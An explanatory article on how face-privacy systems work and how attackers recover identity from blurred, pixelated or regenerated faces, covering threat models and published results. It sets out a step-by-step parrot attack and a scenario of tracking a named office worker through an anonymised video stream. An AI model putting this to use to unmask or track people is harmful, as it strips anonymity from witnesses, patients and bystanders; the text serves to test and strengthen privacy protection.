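# Can protected faces still be matched to people? Identity recognition attacks on face-privacy systems

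## What do face-privacy systems do, and how does a machine recognise a face?

A face-privacy system alters pictures of faces to stop viewers or machines from recognising the people in them. Broadcasters blur the faces of witnesses, doctors disguise patients in published photographs, and some tools add faint noise to a portrait to keep face search engines from indexing it. Researchers call the task face de-identification or face anonymisation. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) reviews 112 methods and dates the first dedicated one to 1996, five years after the first successful automatic face recognition program in 1991.

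An identity recognition attack tries to undo that anonymity. The attacker runs protected images, the outputs of a privacy system, through a recogniser, which is a model that names the person in a face image or judges whether two images show the same person. The attacker may use an ordinary recogniser or first train one on protected faces of people whose identities are already known. A machine may still recognise a face that a human viewer cannot. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face De-identification*, cite work in which neural networks identified people with high accuracy after conventional obscuring such as blur.

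### From photograph to match

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the stages in which a recogniser processes a photograph. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and jaw, then rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. The recogniser then compares embeddings to decide whether faces belong to the same person.

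The early stages, detection and alignment, matter a good deal to recognition accuracy. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential deep recogniser, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors. *CipherFace* (2025), a design for recognition on encrypted data, cites research that attributes up to 42% of overall performance to detection. This complicates privacy testing, because if the detector misses a protected face or crops it badly, the recogniser fails for a reason that has little to do with how much identifying information the picture contains.

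Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, a benchmark built from videos of Brazilian politicians, use a typical set-up. A detector called RetinaFace finds the faces, the aligned crop measures 112 by 112 pixels, and a 50-layer network turns it into 512 numbers. The training method, ArcFace, adjusts the network until images of one person form a tight cluster with a margin between that cluster and everyone else's. No single number has to mean anything by itself, such as the width of a nose. What counts is the direction in which the whole list points, and the usual measure of agreement between two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

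$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides that sum by both their lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

Suppose a recogniser's embedding of each face had only three numbers. Its gallery, the set of images against which it compares an unknown face, holds one picture each of Ana, Ben and Carla, with embeddings (6, 3, 2), (2, −1, 2) and (−2, 1, 2). A new photograph of Ana yields (2, 2, 1). Multiplying each number by the corresponding number in her gallery embedding and adding the results gives 12 + 6 + 2 = 20. Dividing this by the product of the two embeddings' lengths, 3 and 7, gives a similarity of 20/21, or about 0.95. The table adds a photograph of someone who is not in the gallery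 and a protected photograph of Ana.

| Image under test | Embedding | Similarity to Ana | to Ben | to Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of Ana | (2, 2, 1) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Photograph of a stranger | (1, 2, −2) | 0.38 | −0.44 | −0.44 |
| Protected photograph of Ana | (3, −2, 6) | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Two rules can turn these scores into a decision. The nearest-match rule picks the highest score. It identifies Ana correctly from her clear photograph, but it also misidentifies the stranger as Ana, because some gallery face always scores highest. A threshold rule accepts only scores above a set level, say 0.6, and so rejects the stranger. On the protected photograph, both rules wrongly name Ben, whose score is the highest and well above the threshold. Ana still has the second-highest score, so an attacker who looks at the top two candidates would find her.

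The last row also depends on the network that produced it. Another network, or the same one after training on protected faces, would give the same picture a different embedding. Protection changed one recogniser's output in this example, but the picture may still contain traces of Ana.

Real thresholds are lower than 0.6 because, in a space of 512 numbers, the embeddings of unrelated people are nearly at right angles to each other. When Diano and colleagues built their benchmark, their program provisionally labelled a face in a video frame as the politician's if its similarity to the official portrait was at least 0.3, and people then checked every frame. Searching is also fast. With a 128-number version of FaceNet, *CipherFace* reports that detecting, aligning and embedding a face takes about 1.6 seconds, and that once the embeddings exist, more than 1,300 comparisons can be made per second.

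### Naming a face, checking a pair, and scoring the result

Verification decides whether two face images show the same person, as phones and passport gates do. The result depends on the similarity threshold the operator sets. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a verification test that more than 350 algorithms have entered. Its default threshold accepts one in a million pairs of different people as the same person. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, at this threshold, an algorithm ranked just above the middle of the field missed 1.08% of pairs showing the same person in the category where it ranked best.

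Identification means deciding which of N known people a face belongs to. In a closed-set test, the person is always among the N. In an open-set test, the person may be missing, in which case any name the system returns is wrong. Open-set tests therefore need two error rates, one for searches that return a name when the person is absent and one for searches that miss a person who is present. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic research assumes a closed set, while real deployments are open-set. Closed-set results can overstate how well an attacker would do when searching the internet for a face, but they are fairly accurate for a colleague who already knows that the blurred figure is one of eight people in the office.

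The most common score for identification is top-1 accuracy, also called rank-1 accuracy or Recall@1, which is the share of test images whose nearest match is the right person. Recall@k counts a success whenever the right person is among the k nearest matches. Both scores need to be compared with the chance rate, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With N equally likely people, the chance rate is 1/N for top-1 accuracy and k/N for Recall@k.

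Chance rates differ enormously between studies. Chen, Konrad and Ishwar (2018), in *VGAN-Based Image Representation Learning for Privacy-Preserving Facial Expression Recognition*, tested a privacy system on a set of six cartoon characters and a set of eight people, so guessing alone scores 16.7% and 12.5%. Diano and colleagues search a gallery of 70,861 people, where it scores 0.0014%. On their hardest video frames the recogniser reached a top-1 accuracy of 19.10% and a Recall@5 of 41.49%. Next to the 99.97% it reached on easy frames that looks like collapse, yet it is some 13,500 times the chance rate. With eight people, 19% would be barely better than a guess. (The benchmark sorts frames by their similarity to the politician's own portrait, so the hard group consists by construction of faces that match poorly.)

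The choice between a threshold and a ranking matters just as much, as Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) show in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*. They took police-style portraits of 2,123 men and degraded them, in the severest case by shrinking each face to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarging it again. On those faces, a threshold tuned on good pictures recovered under 2% of the people who were in the gallery. They also ran ten separately trained recognisers without a threshold and accepted a name only when all ten ranked the same person first. On the 14-pixel faces, this rule recovered between 28% and 46% of the people present, depending on the gallery, and the accepted name was right at least 97% of the time. The experiment simulates poor cameras rather than privacy filters, but shrinking a face this way is very close to pixelation, so a privacy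 test that counts only threshold failures could pass faces as anonymous when they can still be identified.

### What protection does to a face

The oldest methods degrade the picture. As Cao and colleagues define them, blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, pixelation divides the face into cells and gives every pixel in a cell the same value, and masking puts a black rectangle over the face or its key parts. Blur and pixelation leave a coarse version of the face. A full mask removes the face's pixels, so only the surroundings, such as hair and clothing, can identify the person. Early trials on workplace video, summarised by Wei and colleagues, found that moderate blur hid identity while leaving posture and activity visible. But a later study of people working from home found that blur weak enough to show what someone was doing was too weak to hide their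 identity, because motion and context still revealed it.

Averaging methods mix a face with others. The k-Same algorithm groups k similar faces and replaces each one with the group's average face. Since k people share one picture, a recogniser can identify the right person at most 1/k of the time, provided certain conditions on the data hold. Early versions produced double outlines where the faces did not line up. Later versions aligned the faces first, or grouped only faces of the same sex or expression so that the average kept those attributes.

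Other systems redraw the face from a latent code, the compact internal representation from which a generative model produces an image. The system computes the code of the clear image, changes the part that should carry identity, and generates a new image. *FLUID* (2025) argues for this approach because latent codes already hold fine detail of the input, so an edit can leave everything else in place, whereas full regeneration has to invent pose, skin and lighting. This is also a risk, because the detail kept in the code may include some that identifies the person.

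Replacement avoids the code by erasing the face and having a model generate a synthetic one in its place. DeepPrivacy, the best-known example, keeps the pose and background; a successor, CIAGAN, steers the new face towards a chosen reference identity. Cao and colleagues rank this approach highest for privacy, arguing that the original face never enters the generator and is guaranteed to be deleted. That guarantee covers only what the system erases, and CIAGAN still receives the masked background and facial landmarks (the positions of the eyes, mouth and jaw). *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (Salar, Liu and Zhao, 2025) lets the user mark facial regions that the system leaves unchanged.

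Perturbation aims only to make recognisers fail while friends and family still recognise the person. It changes pixels slightly or hides the change in something natural-looking, such as make-up. The filters in *AuraMask* (2026) push an altered photograph's embedding beyond the distance at which a recogniser counts two images as one person. The design assumes that the recogniser compares an altered photograph with an unaltered one. Wei and colleagues list other weaknesses of perturbation methods, including that ordinary JPEG compression and resizing can weaken or remove the effect before the image reaches a recogniser.

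Protected templates have the opposite aim. A phone converts the face into a representation that looks like noise and sends it to a recognition server, such as a bank's, which can confirm the customer's identity without receiving a viewable face. Encryption can achieve this but is slow, so many designs transform the image instead. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (2023) introduced PartialFace, which discards the low-frequency components that carry most of what people see and picks at random from the remaining channels.

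Mi, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took a different approach with MinusFace, described in *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction*. A network reproduces the face as faithfully as it can, and the method subtracts this copy from the original. Subtracting the pixels directly leaves almost nothing, so MinusFace does the subtraction on a version of the image with 192 frequency channels, which leaves a residue that a recogniser can learn from. It then randomly shuffles the channels and converts the result back to an image.

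In *FaceLinkGen*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) compare perturbation and template systems. They suppose that a face image contains information that models use to identify a person and information that people use. Perturbation is meant to disrupt the information models use and keep the information people use, while template systems do the reverse. Both approaches require the two kinds of information to be separable, but Guo and colleagues suspect that in natural faces they are so strongly correlated that whichever kind a method keeps can be used to recover the other.

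(Wei and colleagues also cover protection before a digital image exists, such as patterned spectacle frames or lenses that blur optically. The methods above all start from a clear digital picture.)

### How generative models draw a face

Redrawing and replacement rest on three kinds of generative model, and identity can slip through each at a different place.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of two networks. The encoder takes an image *x* and outputs the centre and spread of a cloud of possible latent codes; the program draws one code *z* at random from that cloud, and the decoder turns it into an image. Training minimises a cost with two terms, which Chen and colleagues write as

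$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The left-hand term is small when the decoder can reproduce the input from its code. The right-hand term measures how far the cloud *q* differs from a standard bell-shaped distribution *p*, and so limits how much the code can record about any one image. A good reproduction of a face preserves the person's identity, so reducing the left-hand term encourages the code to store identity unless something else in the training opposes it.

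In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator estimates how likely each image is to be a real photograph. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to separate real images from synthetic ones and updating the generator to make them harder to separate. Over many rounds, the synthetic faces become realistic. A generator given only random numbers has no input photograph whose subject it could reveal, though it may reproduce someone from its training set. But it is of little use for protecting a particular photograph, because the new face has to fit the original head, pose and expression. Designers must therefore give the generator information about the original photograph, and that information can also carry clues to the person's identity.

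Chen and colleagues combined the two designs. They replaced the noise-driven generator with an encoder and decoder, and gave the decoder both the latent code and an identity code that specifies which person from the training set the output should resemble. The output no longer has to reproduce the input's pixels. Instead, the discriminator scores whether the image looks real, whose face it shows and which expression the face has. Because the identity code already supplies a face, the encoder doesn't need to pass on the original one, and training should remove it. But training may not remove every trace of the original person, because the part of the discriminator that judges identity learns from real photographs, so training penalises only traces that a recogniser of clear images would detect.

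A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise in many small steps, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate a new face, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the estimated noise step by step until a picture emerges. Many current systems do this on compressed images. *Beyond Inference Intervention* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts of these systems: an encoder that maps pixels to a latent representation, the noise-estimating network, and a decoder that maps the result back to pixels. A condition, such as a text prompt or a face embedding, can steer every step.

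For privacy work the starting noise matters most. Kung, Varanka and colleagues (2025), in *NullFace*, do not begin from fresh noise but run the process backwards on the clear image, a technique known as inversion. It recovers a starting noise, plus a record of the noise at each step, from which the model can rebuild the original almost exactly. They then run it forwards again with one change. A recogniser computes the embedding of the original face, the method flips its sign and scales it by a chosen strength, and this "opposite" embedding steers the drawing away from the person. At each step the program blends two noise estimates, one made with the flipped embedding *c* and one without any:

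$$\hat{\epsilon}=\lambda\,\epsilon(x_t,c)+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$$

The unsteered estimate follows the record of the original image and preserves gaze, expression and head pose, which is the reason for using inversion. Another setting fixes how many steps pass before the steering begins. In an example with 100 steps, a delay of zero produced a picture clearly different from the input, even in body posture, while long delays produced nearly the original. How much of the person survives therefore depends partly on the delay the operator chooses. *Reverse Personalization* (2025), which also uses inversion, reports that the model seems to draw a neutral face first and add characteristic traits later.

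Identity can also leak through the inputs that guide a diffusion model. Yang and colleagues warn that a model guided by the full original image may use the identity cues in it, and that ordinary diffusion training encourages this by rewarding faithful reconstruction. Their own system corrupts the face region before using it as guidance, but still takes landmarks from the clear image to preserve expression and geometry.

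### Why the picture must stay useful

All these channels exist because someone wants to do something with the result. Chen and colleagues point out that a system could withhold the image altogether and release only an estimate of the person's expression, which would protect identity fully and show a viewer nothing. The purposes in the literature vary widely: training face detectors, measuring a pulse from skin colour, following facial movement for a diagnosis, letting friends recognise a holiday photograph. For a protected template the purpose is recognition itself. Wei and colleagues write the designer's problem as a weighted sum to maximise,

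$$\lambda_p P+\lambda_u U+\lambda_q Q+\delta\,\lambda_r S$$

where *P* scores privacy, *U* usefulness for the intended task, *Q* visual quality, and *S* the ability of a key-holder to restore the original, with *δ* set to 0 when nobody needs that. The weights are the designer's choice, so two systems that both count as successful may have made very different bargains.

Guo and colleagues cite an older theoretical result that perfect privacy is possible only if the information needed for the task is decoupled from the private information. This is hard with faces, because the shape of a mouth helps to reveal both a smile and the person's identity. An image can also hold far more information than the task needs, which leaves room for identity. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the task was to tell seven expressions apart, which takes fewer than three bits, and naming one of eight people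 takes exactly three. The 64-by-64-pixel colour image that carries the expression has room for almost 100,000 bits.

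## What can the attacker see, hold or run?

Whether an attacker can exploit the identity left in a protected image depends on who the attacker is. A colleague with the staff directory and a copy of the blurring program has much more to work with than a stranger who comes across the blurred face online. Security researchers describe what an attacker wants and has in a threat model, but studies of face privacy have often not included one. In *FairDeFace*, a framework for testing face-privacy tools, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) complain that papers on GAN-based systems in particular state no clear threat model, and that results are hard to compare because each paper picks its own attack.

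Speech research has defined attackers more carefully, including in shared competitions on speaker anonymisation, which alters a recording to hide who is talking. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), a report on one of these competitions, separates the data attackers can access from what they already know. Face studies mostly use their own labels, though several of the attackers they describe closely match those in speech research.

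### What the attacker wants

In *Robustness Analysis of Face Obscuration*, Hao, Güera and colleagues (2019) ran separate attacks to name a face, verify whether two faces match and restore the original picture. Their naming attack assumes that the person belongs to a known, closed set of candidates. They consider this assumption a weakness of such tests. Verification applies when, for example, a viewer wonders whether a blurred face on the television news belongs to an acquaintance.

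Linkage, or matching pictures of the same person, doesn't require names. For photo-sharing tools, Guo and colleagues consider a web scraper who stores embeddings of faces found online and searches them for other pictures of the same person. Singling out is an even more modest aim. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack on anonymised speech as successful if it isolates exactly one speaker in a dataset, whoever that is.

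The bank needs to know whose protected template its server received, so identifying the customer is not an attack. But the server's operator might still want to see the customer's face. Guo and colleagues therefore count a restoration as successful if the regenerated face passes as the same person, even with a different pose and expression.

### What the attacker has

An attacker may know the method without knowing its settings. Hao and colleagues separate an attacker who has trained only on clear faces (T1), one who has also trained on faces obscured by other methods (T2), and one who knows the exact method and its settings, such as the width of a blur (T3). A blur has few settings, and they are usually the same for every picture. An attacker has more to find out when a system makes random choices. For example, an attacker could have a copy of CIAGAN without knowing which reference identity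 it used for a given photograph.

*Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers* (Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters for speech. The systems it tested made each recording sound like a different "target" speaker. An ignorant attacker did not know the recordings had been changed. A semi-informed attacker knew the algorithm and the rule for choosing targets, but not which targets were chosen. An informed attacker knew all three. The score was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

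When one of the systems drew a new target for every recording, the ignorant attacker's error was 27.38%. The semi-informed and informed attackers both got 6.32%, close to the 4.31% achieved on unaltered speech, so knowing the actual targets didn't help. When a neural converter gave each user one permanent target instead, the informed attacker's error was only 0.20%, presumably because a permanent substitute voice identifies its user. The semi-informed attacker's error was 43.03%, worse than the ignorant attacker's 32.20%, because the semi-informed attacker converted the reference recordings to the wrong targets. It would have done better using the ignorant attacker's simpler method. A test score therefore measures one particular attack, and somebody with the same access may do better. Srivastava and colleagues say that finding the best attacker of a given type is hard.

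The pictures an attacker has matter as much as this knowledge. Labelled clear images are the easiest to get. In *Fairly Private*, Noiret, Ravi and colleagues (2023) imagine a surveillance camera that obscures the faces of people in a building, and a bad actor who gets clear photographs of them from employee files. *FairDeFace* distinguishes between having the same photograph that the tool protected and having a different photograph of the same person. Matching is much easier with the same photograph, because the pose, lighting and expression are identical.

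Labelled protected images are harder to get, but *A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to obtain protected data. Users send it to a service provider, which may attack it or leak it. An attacker can also scrape protected pictures from social media. Scraped pictures are useful for training only if they come with names, though account names would often be enough.

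Query access solves the labelling problem because the attacker chooses the input. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) gives the example of a social media site that anonymises bystanders' faces. Anyone can create paired data by uploading clear pictures and receiving the protected versions. Guo and colleagues add that tools for hiding one's face from search engines must be public to be useful. They also consider an employee who can run a protection program but can't see its design. They test both unlimited and restricted querying, since a third party may control the tool and limit how many pairs an attacker can make.

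Less often, the attacker has access to the encoder's latent codes or wrote the privacy tool. *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs* (2020) reports that a modified face sanitiser could secretly embed a user's identity in pictures that passed the usual privacy checks, and that the identity could be recovered every time.

Information from outside the picture can strengthen any of these attackers. Thiombiano and colleagues assigned the speakers of anonymised recordings fictional home areas that matched census statistics. With 12,800 candidates and the voice alone, a semi-informed attacker isolated one speaker in 38.0% of trials. This is hardly better than chance, since a rule tuned to expect one match will isolate exactly one person by chance about 37% of the time. When the attacker also knew the speaker's small census area and that the speaker lived alone, an average of 24 candidates remained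 and the success rate rose to 71.8%, while the chance rate was still only about 38%. Even the ignorant attacker improved, from 34.3% to 39.5%. For faces, a time stamp or a shift list could reduce the number of candidates in the same way.

### Different names for similar attackers

The oldest classification comes from Newton, Sweeney and Malin (2003), in *Preserving Privacy by De-identifying Facial Images*, the work that introduced k-Same. In naive recognition the attacker compares protected faces with a clear gallery and makes no allowance for the protection. In parrot recognition the attacker applies the same protection to the training images and the gallery, then compares like with like. (They also tried "reverse" recognition, which uses the protected faces as the gallery and searches it with clear ones.)

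When Newton and colleagues put a bar over the eyes in photographs of 200 people, naive recognition was right 2% of the time and parrot recognition 100%. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because they used the same photographs on both sides of the comparison, so parrot recognition only had to match each masked picture with itself. The perfect score shows that the uncovered part of the face differed from person to person, but an attacker with different photographs of the same people would have a harder task. When they blacked out the whole face, neither method did better than guessing.

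Chen and colleagues tested their redrawing system in three scenarios. In scenario I, the attacker trains on clear images labelled with names, and in scenario II, on protected images labelled with the names of the people originally photographed. In scenario III, the attacker trains on latent codes labelled with names and then identifies people from other codes.

Todt and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the protection method but can run it as a black box. The attacker runs a public collection of clear faces through it, trains a network on the resulting pairs of clear and protected faces to undo the protection, and passes the restored faces to an ordinary recogniser. The collection need not include the people under attack. The attacker needs clear photographs of them only for the gallery.

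| What the attacker works with | Newton and colleagues | Speech anonymisation | Chen and colleagues | Todt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser and gallery prepared on clear data | Naive | Ignorant | Scenario I | – |
| Recogniser trained on clear data, gallery protected | – | Lazy-informed | – | – |
| Recogniser trained on named, protected data; settings behind each target item unknown | Parrot | Semi-informed | Scenario II | – |
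| Recogniser trained on named, protected data; settings behind each target item known | Parrot | Informed | – | – |
| Pairs made by querying the tool, used to restore the clear face | – | – | – | General reversal |
| Named latent codes | – | – | Scenario III | – |

The lazy-informed attacker comes from later speech competitions. According to *On the invertibility of a voice privacy system using embedding alignement* (2021), this attacker protects the reference recordings but does not retrain the recogniser. Parrot recognition takes up two rows because a black bar has no hidden settings, so an attacker who knows the method knows everything about it. Scenario II matches the semi-informed attacker less closely. A semi-informed attacker knows the algorithm and uses it to make the training data, whereas the attacker in scenario II could have found a leaked folder of protected, named pictures without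 knowing anything about the program that produced them.

### One camera, four levels of access

Suppose an office with 60 staff streams video of its lobby to a public web page so visitors can see how busy it is. A system like that of Chen and colleagues redraws every face before the video is published. Ana works at the office, and somebody wants to know when she comes and goes.

At the first level, the attacker has only the staff photographs and uses an ordinary face recogniser to compare each redrawn face with them and pick the closest match. This can work against weak protection. Noiret and colleagues trained a classifier on clear pictures of 200 public figures, and it correctly named about 40% of the blurred or pixelated faces. They had obscured each face as heavily as they could while a face detector could still find it. Redrawn faces are much harder to identify, and in tests by Chen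 and colleagues this attack did little better than guessing.

At the second level, the attacker also has protected frames labelled with the identities of the people in them. The attacker can get these without hacking anything, by sitting in the lobby for a few mornings, noting who comes in and matching the notes to the published stream. A classifier trained on these frames can learn what Ana looks like after redrawing, including regularities that a recogniser of clear faces would ignore. But it learns only about people in the notes, which leave out a colleague who joined last week.

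At the third level, the attacker can query the protection system, perhaps through an online demonstration offered by the manufacturer. Running the staff photographs through it gives the attacker labelled examples of all 60 people, including the new colleague. The attacker can also protect thousands of public faces and use the pairs of original and protected images to train a restoration network, or a recogniser that maps protected faces back to ordinary embeddings, as Guo and colleagues do. Either model could help link visitors who appear in no staff file to their photographs elsewhere. Of the four levels, this one probably makes the most difference, because the attacker no longer depends on scarce leaked data.

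At the fourth level the attacker obtains latent codes. For example, the camera might send codes to a server, where the decoder draws the faces, and the attacker might work for the server's operator. The codes come from an earlier stage, before the decoder has added somebody else's face, so they might hold cleaner traces of Ana. They also give the attacker fewer training examples, because each clear image yields one code but many redrawn pictures, one for each substitute identity. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, attackers identified people slightly less often from codes than from redrawn pictures. The encoder alone would be of limited use. The attacker could run it on the staff photographs to make training examples, but would still need the codes from the lobby. Computing those codes requires the clear video, which already shows the faces.

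### Should a test assume that the attacker knows the method?

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Guo and colleagues use it to justify giving their attacker a working copy of each protection tool. Srivastava and colleagues make the same point about speech. If the protection works only while its design is secret, anyone who inspects the code on a user's device can defeat it. With faces, the attacker often doesn't need to inspect the code, because a blur is visible in the image.

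A second reason to assume an informed attacker is that a naive test cannot distinguish scrambling a face from removing its identity. Hanisch and colleagues give the example of a program that cuts a face into blocks and always rearranges them in the same order. A recogniser trained on clear faces would fail on the result, so the program would appear to protect people very well. But the program has removed nothing, and anyone who learns the order can put the blocks back.

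Naive tests are still common. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that scores privacy by using three ready-made recognisers to compare each face before and after protection. Using three recognisers guards against a method that happens to confuse only one, but none of them has been trained on protected faces.

One argument against worst-case testing is that few people would go to so much trouble. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes an attacker who trains only on original surveillance images as realistic, because the threat it considers is large-scale automated matching rather than a determined individual. *Speaker anonymisation using the McAdams coefficient* (2020) leaves out the fully informed attacker as unlikely. Worst-case tests also tend to combine assumptions that favour the attacker. Hanisch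 and colleagues recommend a closed set of a few easily distinguished people, and Todt and colleagues choose high-quality pictures. Each choice makes recognition easier, so a 90% success rate in such a test does not mean that a passer-by in a blurred street scene has a 90% chance of being named.

This objection is right about the scores and about the most extreme attacker. Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret, and in a system that makes fresh random choices for each image, those choices can serve as the key. Guo and colleagues accordingly let their attacker run the program but not see its random seeds. An attacker who knows every random choice has more knowledge than the principle grants, and *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) calls that level of knowledge impractical.

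The objection is much weaker for an attacker who only knows the method. *Anonymizing Speech* rates the semi-informed attacker as the most realistic, and Hao and colleagues say the same of their T3 attacker, which is reasonable for a blur whose only secret parameter is its width. According to Biometric Update's *researchers train software to recognize pixelated faces*, the team that defeated YouTube's own blur tool thought that anyone with basic technical knowledge could use the team's methods.

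An attack can show whether identity survives protection even if nobody could mount it in practice. In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues converted every speaker to the same target voice, so the target could not reveal who was speaking. The informed attacker's error was still only 4.71%, barely above the error for unaltered speech. The converted recordings had therefore kept most of what distinguished the speakers. A result like this shows that an attacker who knows enough can still identify people in the data. It does not show how likely an attack is, which depends on who can get the necessary access and, under European data protection law, on which means of identification people are reasonably likely to use.

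## How does a classifier learn to recognise blurred and pixelated faces?

An attacker who can apply the same blur as a privacy system can manufacture training data for a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. In this case each category is a person. This is the parrot attack, and it takes four steps:

1. Collect several clear photographs of each person the protected face might show, and label them with names.
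2. Run the photographs through the same protection at the same settings, keeping the names attached.
3. Train a classifier on the protected copies.
4. Give the classifier a new protected face and take the name to which it assigns the highest probability.

Training works as it does for any image classifier. The network outputs a probability for every name on the list, and the training program adjusts the network's internal weights *θ* to make this quantity as small as possible:

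$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i\mid T(x_i)\big)$$

Each *x<sub>i</sub>* is one of *n* clear photographs, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the name of the person in it, and *T(x<sub>i</sub>)* is its protected copy. *L* shrinks as the network gives higher probabilities to the right names. Without *T*, the formula would describe how to train an ordinary classifier on clear faces. It does not reward the network for reconstructing the clear face.

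Step 2 requires the protection settings, which an attacker may be able to work out from the picture itself. *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (Gross, Sweeney and colleagues, 2006) presents a program that estimates the block size of a pixelated face. It counts runs of identical or nearly identical pixels along the rows and columns, then chooses one size by a vote.

### Telling two people apart with four numbers

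Suppose a photograph of a face has only 16 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 9 (white). Pixelation replaces each two-by-two block with its average. Ana has a pale forehead, while Ben has a dark fringe and a pale jaw:

$$\text{Ana: }\begin{pmatrix}8&8&8&8\\2&6&6&2\\7&5&5&7\\6&2&2&6\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}6&6\\5&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{Ben: }\begin{pmatrix}3&3&3&3\\2&4&4&2\\7&7&7&7\\8&6&6&8\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\7&7\end{pmatrix}$$

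Ana's top-left block, for example, averages 8, 8, 2 and 6, which gives 6. Each pixelated face is just four grey squares, with no visible eyes or mouth. But Ana's squares are brighter at the top and Ben's are brighter at the bottom, and a classifier trained on such pictures can learn that difference. If a new photograph of Ana, lit from the left, pixelates to 7 and 5 in the top row and 6 and 4 in the bottom row, the top adds up to 12 and the bottom to 10, so the classifier correctly answers "Ana".

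Nobody could redraw Ana's face from those squares alone, because about 69 billion different 16-pixel pictures produce the same four averages as her original photograph. *Privacy Blur* (2025), a study of how to release image data safely, treats reversal and recognition as separate threats. It argues that pixelation at suitable settings is irreversible because it destroys information. Recognition needs much less information than reversal, because the classifier only has to choose between Ana and Ben.

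A naive attack, which uses a recogniser trained on clear faces, can fail on the same pictures. The recogniser might have learned to separate the two people by the contrast between each eye and the pixel beside it, which is 4 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Pixelation makes all the pixels within a block equal, so this contrast drops to 0 for both. Since 0 is closer to 2 than to 4, the recogniser labels every pixelated face as Ben.

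The parrot attack has a limit too. If a third person's face also averaged to 6, 6, 5 and 5, the classifier could not tell that picture from Ana's, however much it was trained. Such collisions are more likely with larger blocks or a longer list of people.

### From eigenfaces to neural networks

Newton and colleagues, whose 2003 study became a journal article in 2005, used a recogniser called Eigenfaces, which subtracts an average face from each photograph and describes what remains as a mixture of standard patterns of light and dark. For the parrot tests, they recomputed these patterns from protected pictures. When a mask covered the eyes and nose, naive recognition scored 1% and parrot recognition scored 100%. Against pixelation, the naive attack already scored 99%, so a parrot attack could add little. They tried blocks of 15 to 30 pixels on faces 99 pixels wide, but here too they matched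 each photograph with an altered copy of itself.

Gross and colleagues removed that advantage by using two photographs of each of 275 people, with different expressions. The same type of recogniser was right 40% of the time when it compared faces pixelated in 8-pixel blocks with a gallery of clear photographs. They then had their program detect the block size and pixelate the gallery to match. Accuracy rose above the level for unaltered photographs at every setting except the coarsest. Averaging the pixels in each block probably also smooths away small differences in expression and alignment between two pictures of the same person.

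Neural networks made the attack work without hand-designed patterns. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) tested pixelation, YouTube's face blur and P3, a scheme for sharing photographs on sites the user doesn't trust. P3 splits a JPEG into a public picture and a small encrypted one. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 coefficients, one for its average brightness and 63 for patterns within it. P3 encrypts the average and every coefficient above a threshold, and puts the threshold value in their place in the public picture. A lower threshold hides more. P3's designers had found that standard programs for detecting and recognising faces failed on the public pictures, which amounts to a naive test.

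McPherson and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of dataset and protection. For faces, each network had three layers that detect local patterns, followed by two that combine those patterns to identify the person. They used press photographs of 530 celebrities from one dataset, FaceScrub, with about 115 training pictures and 10 test pictures per person. The other dataset, from AT&T, had 40 people, with eight training pictures and two test pictures each. The researchers obscured the whole image, so the networks could not use an unobscured background.

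YouTube offered only an on/off switch for its blur. To get blurred examples, the researchers turned the AT&T faces into videos, uploaded them, switched the blur on and downloaded the results. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the classifier ranked the right name first or among the first five.

| Protection | 530 people, top-1 | 530 people, top-5 | 40 people, top-1 | 40 people, top-5 |
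|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.49 | 86.06 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Pixelation, 2-pixel blocks | 71.53 | 83.74 | 95.00 | 100 |
| Pixelation, 4-pixel blocks | 69.91 | 82.08 | 96.25 | 100 |
| Pixelation, 8-pixel blocks | 65.25 | 79.13 | 95.00 | 98.75 |
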